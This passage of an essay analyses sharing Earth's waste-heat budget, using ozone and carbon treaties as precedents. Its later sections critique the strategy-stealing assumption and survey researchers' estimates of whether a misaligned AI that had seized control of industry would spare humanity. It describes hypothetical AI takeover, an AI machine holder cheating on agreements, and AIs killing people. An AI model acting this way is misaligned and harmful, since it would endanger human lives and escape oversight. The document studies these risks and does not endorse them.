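| Global waste heat | Everyone, but unevenly | Weeks around a latitude belt | Months in the air, decades or longer in the ocean |

Ordinary property rights work well for the first two rows. A farmer who owns a field can refuse to sell it, and a buffer of empty land can keep the heat islands around data centres away from neighbours. River water is harder because an upstream owner can take or foul it without suffering any harm. But the people downstream know who is to blame, and neighbouring states have signed hundreds of treaties about shared rivers.

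A released gas spreads beyond its owner's control, as happened with CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Most factories that made them were in the northern hemisphere, but the worst ozone loss was over Antarctica. NOAA (2026) explains that air currents carry CFCs into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them down there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone with the help of clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Where the damage occurs therefore depends on temperature and sunlight, and hardly at all on where the factory is.

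Waste heat spreads less evenly than any long-lived gas because some of it escapes to space before it can spread. The air above one square metre of ground stores about ten million joules for each degree of warming. Each degree also increases the planet's heat loss by 1.3 to 3.3 W/m², depending on how many feedbacks one counts. At that rate, the air would lose most of its added heat within one to three months if nothing replaced it. Winds can carry heat around the globe at the same latitude in a few weeks, but air takes about a year to move between hemispheres. Waste heat from a holder in Canada would therefore warm Russia and Germany more than Argentina. Argentina would still warm, because ocean currents and shifting tropical winds carry some of the heat south, and because a warmer northern hemisphere puts more water vapour into the air.

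### The argument that nobody can opt out

These facts support a general argument about property on a shared planet:

1. Industry on a large enough scale releases heat or matter into the air or the sea.
2. The air and the sea carry it to everyone.
3. No owner can keep it out.
4. Therefore, any large enough holder changes the conditions in which all the others live, whatever they own.

The argument is valid, but each premise has exceptions.

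Industry powered by solar panels floating on dark sea adds almost no heat, about 0.04 watts for each watt of electricity. A holder could run 1,000 TW of machines this way and use only 40 TW of its heat allowance. But moving energy around on this scale changes the weather. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, solar panels in the Sahara dried the Amazon. Cleaner power therefore removes much of the warming, but neighbours are still affected by where the holder chooses to put its panels.

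A factory in a high orbit sends less than 1% of its heat to the Earth. If it also gets its materials from asteroids, it is the clearest exception to the argument, since almost nothing it releases reaches anyone else. A factory launched from the ground is a weaker exception because of the rocket exhaust and debris.

**Harm too small to matter.** At standard climate sensitivity, about 65 TW of added heat would warm the Earth by 0.1 °C. That is more than three times what the whole world uses today, and no present company or country comes close, so the argument does not yet apply to waste heat. Holders below 65 TW still cannot all be treated as harmless, because ten of them just under that level could together add about 1 °C. For some chemicals the threshold is far lower. A few factories making a banned gas can measurably delay the recovery of the ozone layer.

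Rich owners can partly protect themselves by cooling and filtering the air in their buildings and growing vegetables under glass, but they cannot do the same for a wheat field, a forest or a coral reef. Cheap robots might one day build very large sealed domes that keep out the outside climate. For the foreseeable future, though, most food will grow in the open, so nearly everyone will still depend on a shared climate.

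The most serious objection is that a holder could cancel all of its own heat. A holder releasing 100 TW could cover bright desert with material that reflects 85% of sunlight instead of 35%. Under 260 W/m² of sunlight, the ground would reflect an extra 130 W/m², and about three quarters of that would escape to space. Covering roughly a million square kilometres, the area of Egypt, would offset all 100 TW. This method uses only the holder's own land, unlike particles in the stratosphere, which dim sunlight for everyone.

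White ground far from the machines would probably reduce rainfall at the desert's edge, by the reverse of the process through which dark panels increase it. Putting the machines in the same desert would avoid most of this, and the neighbours might notice very little. Dust would dull the surface, so robots would have to keep cleaning it for as long as the machines ran. Reflection would not prevent ocean acidification or ozone damage, so the holder would have to capture its gases as well.

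A large holder can avoid harming the others by offsetting its effects, so the conclusion should be narrower than the argument suggests. A large holder on Earth changes everyone's conditions unless it acts to prevent this. The other holders could offset those effects only at their own expense, and owning more land does not help them make the large holder do it.

### Sharing out 510 terawatts

Suppose people accept 1 W/m² of added heat. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so the heat allowance is

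1 W/m² × 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> m² = 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> W = 510 TW

This is about 25 times today's energy use and would add about 0.8 °C at standard climate sensitivity.

Two holders have to share the air, ocean and heat budget. The larger is a company with automated factories that owns 80% of the land, where 30% of the world's people live, and uses 95% of the energy. The smaller is a farming country with the remaining 20% of the land, 70% of the people and 5% of the energy use.

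| Rule for dividing the allowance | Large holder's quota | Small holder's quota |
|---|---|---|
| By land | 408 TW | 102 TW |
| By head | 153 TW | 357 TW |
| By present use | 484 TW | 26 TW |

The small holder gets fourteen times as much under one rule as under another, so the two would probably take a long time to agree. The next table gives the warming if they agree to divide by land and one of them then exceeds its quota by 510 TW.

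| What the holders do | Total added heat | Warming for the large holder | Warming for the small holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their quotas | 510 TW | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| The large holder exceeds its quota | 1,020 TW | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| The small holder exceeds its quota | 1,020 TW | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| The large holder exceeds its quota and the small one shuts down all its machines | 918 TW | 1.4 °C | 1.4 °C |

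The last two columns are identical because warming depends only on the total. In the bottom row, the small holder gives up all its machines and avoids less than 0.2 °C of warming. Its quota restricts its own activity but does not protect it from warming caused by others.

In practice, the holder that released the heat would warm somewhat more than the other. Land also warms faster than sea, and the Arctic faster than the tropics, whoever causes the warming.

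### Choosing a rule

Dividing the heat budget by land area would give every landowner about 3.4 watts per square metre, roughly the heat an ordinary suburb releases. Whoever could buy or conquer the most territory could then release the most heat. This rule would also give landowners the ocean's share of the budget, although the ocean covers 71% of the planet and most of it has no owner.

Dividing the heat allowance equally among people would give each person about 61 kilowatts, some 25 times the average use today. This is the easiest rule to defend morally, since a landless person needs a tolerable climate as much as a landowner does. In an automated economy, however, somebody would have to decide who counts as a person. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, governments recognise robots as legal persons. If each robot received a quota, a company could claim more of the allowance by building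 more robots.

Allocating quotas by present use is often the easiest rule to agree on, because the largest users have the most power to block a deal and this rule requires them to change the least. European governments used a version of it when they began to limit industrial carbon emissions, giving most permits free to existing polluters. If users expect the rule, each has a reason to expand before use is measured, which could start the race the quotas are meant to prevent.

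If quotas could be traded, their initial division would matter less for the climate. If they were allotted per person and the farming country needed only 30 of its 357 TW, it could rent the rest to the company. The total would stay at 510 TW, the machines would run where they were most useful, and the rent would go to the people who held the quotas. The initial division would then mostly determine who profited. For people who no longer earned wages, an equal share of the heat allowance could provide a valuable income, provided that the company had to pay.

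Whatever the rule, shares of the heat allowance are safer set as percentages than as fixed amounts. In 1922, negotiators divided the Colorado River by promising fixed volumes to the upstream and downstream states. They had measured the flow in unusually wet years, so they promised more water than the river normally carries, and the states are still arguing about the shortfall. The heat allowance is just as uncertain, because the amount that causes 0.8 °C of warming could be anywhere from about 380 to 610 TW, given the likely range of climate sensitivity. If it turned out to be 380 TW, holders that had already built machines for 510 TW would be reluctant to switch a quarter of them off.

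Regulators would also have to set quotas on added heat rather than energy use. A quota on energy use would treat a fusion plant and a floating solar panel alike, although the fusion plant adds at least 50 times as much heat for the same electricity. Greenhouse gas emissions should count toward the same allowance, because they add to the same total warming.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy ozone, is the best evidence that countries can share a global limit. Every country eventually signed it, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that governments have now phased out 99.5% of these substances.

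The ozone layer is recovering slowly, with large swings from year to year. The World Meteorological Organization ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole among the five weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). In 2026 a strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres. NOAA scientists estimate that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. They expect the layer to recover later this century.

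Limiting CFCs was easier than limiting heat would be. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Rich countries pay poorer ones to switch, through a fund that will have $695 million for 2027–2029, less than 0.2% of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. The treaty also restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so staying out brought little advantage. Waste heat has no real substitute, and the closest equivalent would be to replace fusion with solar panels at sea.

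Air measurements have revealed at least one serious breach. Production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, should have stopped worldwide by 2010. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes how data from two networks of remote stations showed its concentration falling by only 0.5% a year instead of 0.8%. The gap between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Measurements of individual plumes downwind of East Asia then linked about 60% (±40 percentage points) of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped by about a quarter.

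The breach did little lasting harm. The extra emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes and will delay global ozone recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years. Chinese authorities could close illegal factories once they knew about them. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the country's phase-out of CFC-12, a related gas, has succeeded.

However, the increase began in 2013 and was not published until five years later. That was soon enough for a gas that stays in the atmosphere for half a century. But in an economy that doubled every year, output would grow 32-fold in five years, and a holder that began at its quota of 408 TW would be releasing about 13,000 TW, above the runaway threshold in the model of Leconte and colleagues.

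### What the treaty left out

Negotiators exempted CFCs and similar chemicals when factories use them as ingredients for other products. They assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates the typical leak at 3.6%. Reported use of these ingredients rose 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly to make plastics for car batteries and replacements for other refrigerants. If the leaks continue, ozone over the middle latitudes will recover in about 2073 instead of 2066.

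Negotiators could easily make the same mistake with waste heat. At 0.04 W/m², it is small enough to leave out of any climate agreement today, but they might find it much harder to add once powerful companies depended on the exemption.

Verification also needs upkeep. At the treaty's November 2026 meeting, governments discussed why the air contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions account for. They encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

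Large amounts of waste heat would be easier to find than a leaking gas. A site that released 1 TW over 10,000 square kilometres, about the area of Lebanon, would give off 100 W/m², and satellites with infrared cameras would almost certainly detect it. Satellite images could also show whether solar panels supplied the power. Small sites would be harder to count. The total waste heat would show up in the Earth's energy imbalance, but heat has no chemical signature, so inspectors could not trace it to its source the way they traced CFC-11.

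### Quotas for carbon

Governments have had less success with carbon dioxide. Scientists can state the limit just as clearly, but governments have not agreed on who may emit what remains. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a chosen temperature. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, so another 1,300 billion tonnes or so would raise warming from today's 1.4 °C to 2 °C. The budget is smaller after allowing for other gases.

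The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding emissions quotas. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was about to miss its target, with no penalty beyond some criticism. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Yearly global emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1997.

Quotas have worked better where an authority could punish those who broke them. Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the European Union have had to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A company that falls short pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still owes the permits. Emissions from these sites have fallen by about half. Part of the fall came from cheap wind and solar power and from some heavy industry moving abroad, but very few companies ignored the limit. European courts and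 governments have far more power than any steelworks, but no authority has comparable power over the United States or China.

Hardin's remedy for overuse of a commons was mutual coercion, agreed on by the majority of the people affected. A majority can coerce a bank robber because it has the police, but the largest user of a shared atmosphere, which most needs restraining, is also the hardest to restrain. Trade sanctions might work against a country that needs foreign food, chips or customers, but an automated economy that made everything for itself would have little to lose from them.

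### The clean-AI pledge

In November 2026, governments had a chance to set limits specifically for AI. Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate talks, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a pledge on AI's environmental effects. ITU (2026) describes the pledge as a commitment to measurable actions, tracked yearly until 2030 to ensure accountability.

Signatories to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* affirm that its aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations". They promise, for example, to use more low-emission power, buy efficient equipment and support better reporting. Governments can also tick boxes in an annex to show which further steps interest them. The pledge contains no cap, quotas or penalty. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, responded with a statement titled *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition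 into Accountability* (2026).

Most of the largest users did not endorse the pledge. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports 90 endorsements at the launch, including nine countries. South Korea was the only sizeable country among them, and Alibaba was the only big technology company. The United States has left the UN climate process. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but announced that by 2030 it would cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% from its 2019 level. Because that target limits emissions per unit of electricity, Amazon could meet it and still emit more in total if its electricity use tripled over the same period.

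The pledge may still help with measurement, because it promotes common standards for reporting AI's use of energy and water. Those reports would make it easier to set quotas later and to see who exceeded them. But the pledge treats all zero-emission power as equally clean. A signatory could meet the pledge's aims with 1,000 TW of electricity from fusion, which would release at least 2,000 TW of heat, about four times the allowance that the two holders were trying to share.

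## Why owning a fair share does not protect against shared damage

Some AI risk researchers hope that humanity could manage without heat quotas as long as it kept most of the world's resources. This hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much influence (Paul Christiano, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, 2019). If people started with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

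Christiano means flexible influence, such as money, computers or land, because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run. They also need AI systems of their own that do what they want. The assumption fails if nobody knows how to build such systems, and he considers this the most important way it could fail.

The name comes from the theory of board games. In some symmetric games, such as five-in-a-row, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

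### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano's figure of 99% comes from a proof by the researcher Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of n players chooses an action, and the game then gives each player a share of a prize. Nobody can get less than nothing, and the shares always add up to one:

s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub> = 1

The game is also symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares. The result may depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

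Suppose an unaligned AI controls one of 100 players and people control the other 99. If every human player independently follows the AI's strategy, all 100 are in the same position and expect the same share of the prize. The shares add up to one, so each player expects 1/100 and people together expect 99/100. In general, a coalition with a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average.

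People can do this without acting as a single bloc. If the AI controls ten players out of a thousand, the rest can split into 99 groups of ten, and each group only has to coordinate as well as the AI's ten do. But they have to know the AI's strategy and adapt it to their own circumstances, because a plan that suits someone who owns deserts may be useless to someone who owns forests. Taylor does not know how to do this in general and leaves it as an open problem.

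The proof shows that an equally good strategy exists, but people could still find it too late. If two holders have equal industries that can double every year, and one starts growing a year after the other, the later one will have a third of the total instead of half.

Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to the truth that people can mostly act as if it were true and then study how it might fail. He lists eleven ways it could. Of the 23 readers who gave a probability that the approximation is good enough, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. They were volunteers on a forum, so their answers show little except that the assumption is controversial even among people who take the subject seriously.

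### A prize that can shrink

The proof depends on a prize whose size the players cannot change, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. This condition fails for industry on a shared planet, because a large enough holder changes the conditions in which all the others live.

Suppose instead that the shares add up to V, a total that falls as the Earth warms. The symmetry still holds, so people who copy the AI still get 99% of V. But if everyone's growth together reduces V from 1 to 0.3, people end up with 0.297, less than a third of the 0.99 they would have had if everyone had held back.

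Christiano treats the total as nearly fixed because he is thinking of influence over everything that civilisation might ever reach, and most of that is distant stars. Decisions made now might shift people's arrival there by a few decades, which hardly matters over the lifetime of a star. This is reasonable for galaxies, but it doesn't apply to the Earth's climate, which a few decades of fast industrial growth could ruin.

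### Equal damage, unequal harm

The same warming also harms holders unequally, because they need different things from the planet. A silicon solar panel loses about 0.4% of its output for each degree it warms. Maize loses about 7% of its yield for each degree of global warming, unless farmers adapt. When the air is saturated with moisture at 35 °C, sweat cannot evaporate, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours. A data centre in the same air would need more power for cooling, but its chips can run at 80 °C.

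Food is an even starker case because machines don't need farmland. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, they can therefore cover it with solar panels while people starve.

A forum commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) calls Christiano's assumption more or less totally false, because unaligned AIs could cause food shortages or remove the oxygen from the air. This would hurt people and their AI systems far more than people could hurt the unaligned AIs by the same means. The commenter also mentions wars and pandemics. Much of this would be deliberate attack, but industry could easily cause food shortages as a side effect. It is much less likely to remove the oxygen, since burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up only about a quarter of 1% of it.

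Christiano lists human fragility among his eleven failures. His example is an AI that gains an advantage by threatening to wreck the ecosystems people rely on. In an industrial explosion, the same ecosystems would suffer even without a threat if the AI simply built factories and ignored the consequences.

He adds that the asymmetry could go the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. That is true of some kinds of pollution. Haze that blocked a tenth of the sunlight would cut a solar-powered holder's electricity by about a tenth, while people could live under it, though with poorer harvests. But a machine holder has little reason to limit warming until cooling its equipment becomes expensive, and by then much of the planet could be too hot for people to work outdoors.

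If such a holder fills its land with fusion plants, people can still do the same on theirs, and they will keep their share of the world's industry. But doing so will add to the heat, which only people suffer from.

### A race in which both sides suffer

A simple game shows how much this difference matters. Two holders start with equal industries, and people run both of them. Each holder can stop at 250 TW of added heat or race to 1,000 TW. A holder gains one point for each per cent of the world's industry it ends up with and loses ten points for each degree of extra warming.

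| What the holders do | Added heat | Warming | Holder A's score | Holder B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 500 TW | 0.8 °C | 42 | 42 |
| Only A races | 1,250 TW | 1.9 °C | 61 | 1 |
| Only B races | 1,250 TW | 1.9 °C | 1 | 61 |
| Both race | 2,000 TW | 3.0 °C | 20 | 20 |

If B holds back, A gets 61 points by racing and 42 by holding back. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 20 points each instead of the 42 each would get if both held back. Their shares of industry always add up to 100%, but their combined score falls from 84 to 40.

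In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes competition of this kind as negative-sum, meaning that it leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. An arms race is the standard example. He is fairly optimistic about such races because every side would gain from an agreement to stop, and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

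The two holders could enforce their agreement by each threatening to race if the other did. Suppose that they choose again every year and that, once either has cheated, both race in every later year. A holder that cheats gains 19 points in the first year and loses 22 in each year after that. Each holder therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it values next year's points at least 46% as much as this year's, which most governments and companies probably would if they could see the danger clearly. Real industry can't quadruple overnight and the ocean delays the warming, so a cheat would suffer later than in the game, which would weaken the threat somewhat.

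### When heat costs one side nothing

Now suppose that an unaligned AI runs holder B, and that its machines work equally well at any of these temperatures. The AI scores outcomes only by its share of industry. The people who run A score them as before.

| What the holders do | People's score | Machine holder's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 42 | 50 |
| Only the people race | 61 | 20 |
| Only the machine holder races | 1 | 80 |
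| Both race | 20 | 50 |

Each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. But the machine holder gets 50 points whether both race or both hold back, so it gains nothing from an equal agreement. It will refuse the agreement if inspections reduce its score.

The threat that kept the human holders honest also fails to deter the machine holder. If the machine holder cheats, it gets 80 points for a year, then falls back to 50 when the people respond by racing. It would have scored 50 by keeping its word, so it can only gain from cheating, however patient it is.

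People could still offer the machine holder a larger share. Two human holders would both prefer an agreement to a race under any split of the 500 TW that gave each more than 28% of the industry. The machine holder needs more than 50%, so people can have anything between 28% and 50%. If the two sides settle in the middle, people get 39%. They would then be giving up 11 percentage points of the industry for a tolerable climate, even though they began with half of everything and could copy every move their rival made.

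Paying the machine holder also gives it something to lose. If it received 61% under the agreement, it would gain about 23 points in the first year by cheating and lose 11 in each later year. It would keep the agreement if it valued the next year's points at least two thirds as much as the current year's. Such an agreement is possible but harder to reach and easier to break than one between two holders who both need a cool planet. The people also have to fund the whole payment.

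The penalty of ten points per degree is arbitrary, and a higher one makes the people's position worse. At 30 points per degree, the people would score −40 if both sides raced and −37 if they let the machine holder race alone. They would do better to stop and accept a fifth of the world's industry, even though they could still copy the machine holder's strategy.

Heat could also reduce the people's share directly, because they would have to spend money on surviving it. Suppose that cooling, flood defences and indoor farms take 30% of their output and they reinvest the rest, while the machine holder reinvests everything, and that each side's growth rate is proportional to the fraction of output it reinvests. By the time the machine holder's industry has doubled three times, the people's industry has grown about 4.3-fold. Their share has fallen from 50% to 35%, and they have lost influence,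 even though nobody has taken anything from them.

### Contests that agreement cannot fix

Carlsmith distinguishes negative-sum races from failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which competition favours worse values even if it wastes nothing. He thinks people often confuse the two, although they need different remedies. One of his examples of a disadvantage that good values could have in such a contest is the need to protect "frail biological humans".

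His main example is an AI with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Two ordinary rivals might agree to stop burning through resources because both want to use them for something later. A locust-like AI has no later use in mind and values the consumption itself. In the game, it would refuse even 61% of 500 TW, because it wants to run as many terawatts as it can. Nobody knows how likely such an AI is. The indifferent machine holder is a milder case, and perhaps a more plausible one, since an AI could pursue almost any goal without needing a cool planet.

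The usual remedy for contests of this kind is to prevent or restrict the competition, for example by banning AI with such values or limiting how fast anyone may grow. Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening, because an authority strong enough to impose those limits on everyone could become a tyranny or stop all progress. A cap on waste heat seems less dangerous than most such limits, because it restricts one measurable quantity and leaves the holders free to do what they like under the cap or to expand away from the Earth. Somebody would still need enough power to enforce it against the largest holder.

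A reckless rival can gain an advantage even if no damage occurs. A critic of the strategy-stealing assumption posted a game online in which a careful player scores 3 for winning, 2 if its rival wins and 0 if both are ruined. The reckless player scores 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. The careful player goes first, and each player on its turn can take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles, each has a 50% chance of winning.

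The reckless player would gamble on its turn, because that gives it 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.5 for waiting. The careful player anticipates this and gives up, because that gives it 2 points, compared with an average of 1.8 for gambling first and 1.2 for waiting. Something similar could happen with industrial growth if one side were willing to risk passing a climate threshold and the other were not. The settlement would look peaceful and the planet would be undamaged, but the careful side would have lost everything it was competing for.

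### Influence over a future beyond the Earth

The best reply is that the Earth is a tiny part of what people could eventually own. Nearly all of the Sun's output misses it, and there are many billions of other stars. If people have 99% of the machines and some of those machines are already in space, a ruined Earth would barely reduce their long-run influence. Their share might also be fairly safe in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage there at perhaps 80%, and expects that unrestrained competition with locust-like AI would waste about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident about how wars in space would go.

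People with a large majority would also have better options than copying. Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. In a comment on his post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agrees that people with 99% of the resources would probably keep at least that much if they had solved alignment and were not fighting one another. But Shah is a little confused about how this situation would arise, because he mostly worries about futures in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway.

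A majority would have to act early, because a small share can grow quickly. Suppose that people have accepted 510 TW of added heat and that a machine holder has 1% of it, or about 5 TW. If its industry doubled every year, it could release the whole 510 TW by itself in less than seven years. It would look harmless for most of that time, since after four years it would still be using only about a sixth of the allowance. A majority that waited for clear evidence of harm would then have less than three years to agree on a response and carry it out.

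People might give up less by compensating the holder than by stopping it. One per cent of the Sun's output is 20 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People could offer a holder that much extra energy in space if it left the Earth's heat budget alone, and accepting might do little more than delay its plans. The offer should appeal to any AI that cares mainly about the distant future. It might appeal less to one that wanted results soon, or that doubted people would keep their promise once it had given up its factories on Earth. Compensation also creates a bad incentive, because other holders would learn that they could get something for having a heat-tolerant machine even if nobody switched it on.

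These replies make the strategy-stealing assumption more believable, but only as a claim about influence. Someone with forty years left to live gains nothing from owning part of another galaxy. If a few thousand people survived in sealed habitats and their AI systems secured 99% of everything within reach, while nearly everyone else died of heat or hunger, humanity would still have kept its share of flexible influence. That measure leaves out the harm to those who died, many of whom may never have owned any of the 99%, since resources "in human hands" could belong to very few people.

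Christiano acknowledges that people may need to survive to work out what they want, and writes that in an extreme case AI systems might store them and revive them later. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was necessary. He also thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary.

People who care about the present could instead spend more of their wealth on keeping the Earth habitable and accept less influence later. In one of Christiano's examples, people own 99% of the world but spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the distant future, while an unaligned AI spends all of its 1%. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence. Most people alive today would be far better off with 90% of the distant future and a habitable planet than with 99% and an uninhabitable one. But their own restraint alone cannot keep the planet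 habitable while the AI's industry keeps doubling.

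## Whether a powerful AI would slow down to keep Earth habitable

If an AI gained control of most of the world's industry, people's lives would depend on how it chose to run the factories. Researchers who debate this mostly agree that an AI with no concern for people would make the Earth uninhabitable. They disagree about whether it would have any concern, and about how much would be enough. Very little might be enough, because an AI that expected to spread through the universe would lose almost nothing by growing a month more slowly on Earth.

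### An indifferent AI

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is entirely indifferent to people and other sentient life. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for over two decades. He argues that more power and resources help with almost any goal, as does MIRI's *The Problem*. He concludes that such an AI would take whatever was worth the effort of collecting, including the energy in living things. Soares recalls, without having checked it for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land, where plants hold about 100 million joules per square metre and a day's sunlight brings about 15 million. But an AI could burn the plants only once, and all the world's plants contain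 less than half as much energy as the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas.

The Sun is a much larger source of energy. An AI could surround it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze in their shadow. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks it would be easier for the first one to kill everybody than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that even several AI guards per person would take very few resources compared with everything else such an AI could own.

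Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has made the same argument about waste heat. *Forget woke chatbots* quotes him telling a podcast that if fusion plants and computing centres multiplied without limit, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

### The price of a month

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano agrees that an AI growing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. He considers climate damage from industrial by-products a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere, and he considers the energy in living things negligible. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He puts the AI's gain from killing people at only a billionth to a trillionth more resources.

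The philosopher Toby Ord supplies the figures needed to check this. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are constantly moving beyond the reach of anything that leaves the Earth later. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year. A month's delay therefore costs

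1/12 × 1/(5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup>

or about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Even a delay of a million years would cost only one part in 5,000. These fractions are almost the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

An AI might even have selfish reasons to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

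In a forum thread about why people say AI would "boil the oceans", one participant guessed that letting the Earth get that hot would speed up an AI's expansion by several days, possibly a few months, and at most several years. (Boiling the oceans would take centuries or more, so any time saved would come from not having to limit industry.) This participant expected the oceans to survive because the gain was so small and because people's wishes would probably still matter somewhat, even after an AI takeover. The participant also expected powerful AIs to have learned to make peace with one another by then. Another participant made an estimate like Freitas's of the heat from microscopic robots, but doubted that AIs would want to release so much.

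### What the arithmetic leaves out

The fraction is tiny only for an AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present. If an AI values resources 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of their value, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. Even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, far lower than any company uses, it would lose about 80 parts in a million.

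The calculation also assumes that the AI can quickly continue its growth somewhere else. Suppose it stops expanding on Earth at the heat limit, when its industry in space is 1% as large. The industry in space needs between six and seven doublings to catch up. If it doubles every month, the AI loses about half a year. If it doubles every year, the AI loses nearly seven years, or about one part in 750 million of the reachable universe. Christiano's figure of one month therefore requires either very fast doubling or a large head start in space. His broader point still holds, though, because even a seven-year delay is a tiny loss for a patient AI.

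By delaying a month, an AI would lose only a small fraction of the universe, but that fraction is about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars. One critic compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. In the same way, an AI could slightly prefer a world with people in it and still always choose the extra stars.

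The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for us while giving up almost none of the Sun's energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, about the same fraction, and says Arnault would refuse. Christiano argues the other side by comparing the AI to humanity, which spends much more than a trillionth of the world's income, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods that many people doubt exist.

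Both comparisons are fair. Arnault's refusal shows that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do it, and Christiano never claimed that it was. He claims that when keeping Earth habitable would take so small a share of an AI's resources, the AI's motives matter far more than the resources, so the argument should be about whether it would care at all.

### Greenblatt's estimates

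Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify those motives in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that one or more misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the subject very speculative, so all his probabilities are personal judgements.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, perhaps because of its training, or it might spare them in exchange for something from others. For example, it could one day meet aliens who would reward it for having spared us. Some researchers think it might also honour unspoken bargains with civilisations it could never contact, with each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do. In a later comment, Greenblatt attributed roughly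 60% of his estimate to trade and 40% to the AI's kindness.

He puts the chance that slight concern would not be enough at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because the AI might care a great deal. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives a 72% chance that people are spared, which he raises slightly because some AIs might not want fast growth. He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

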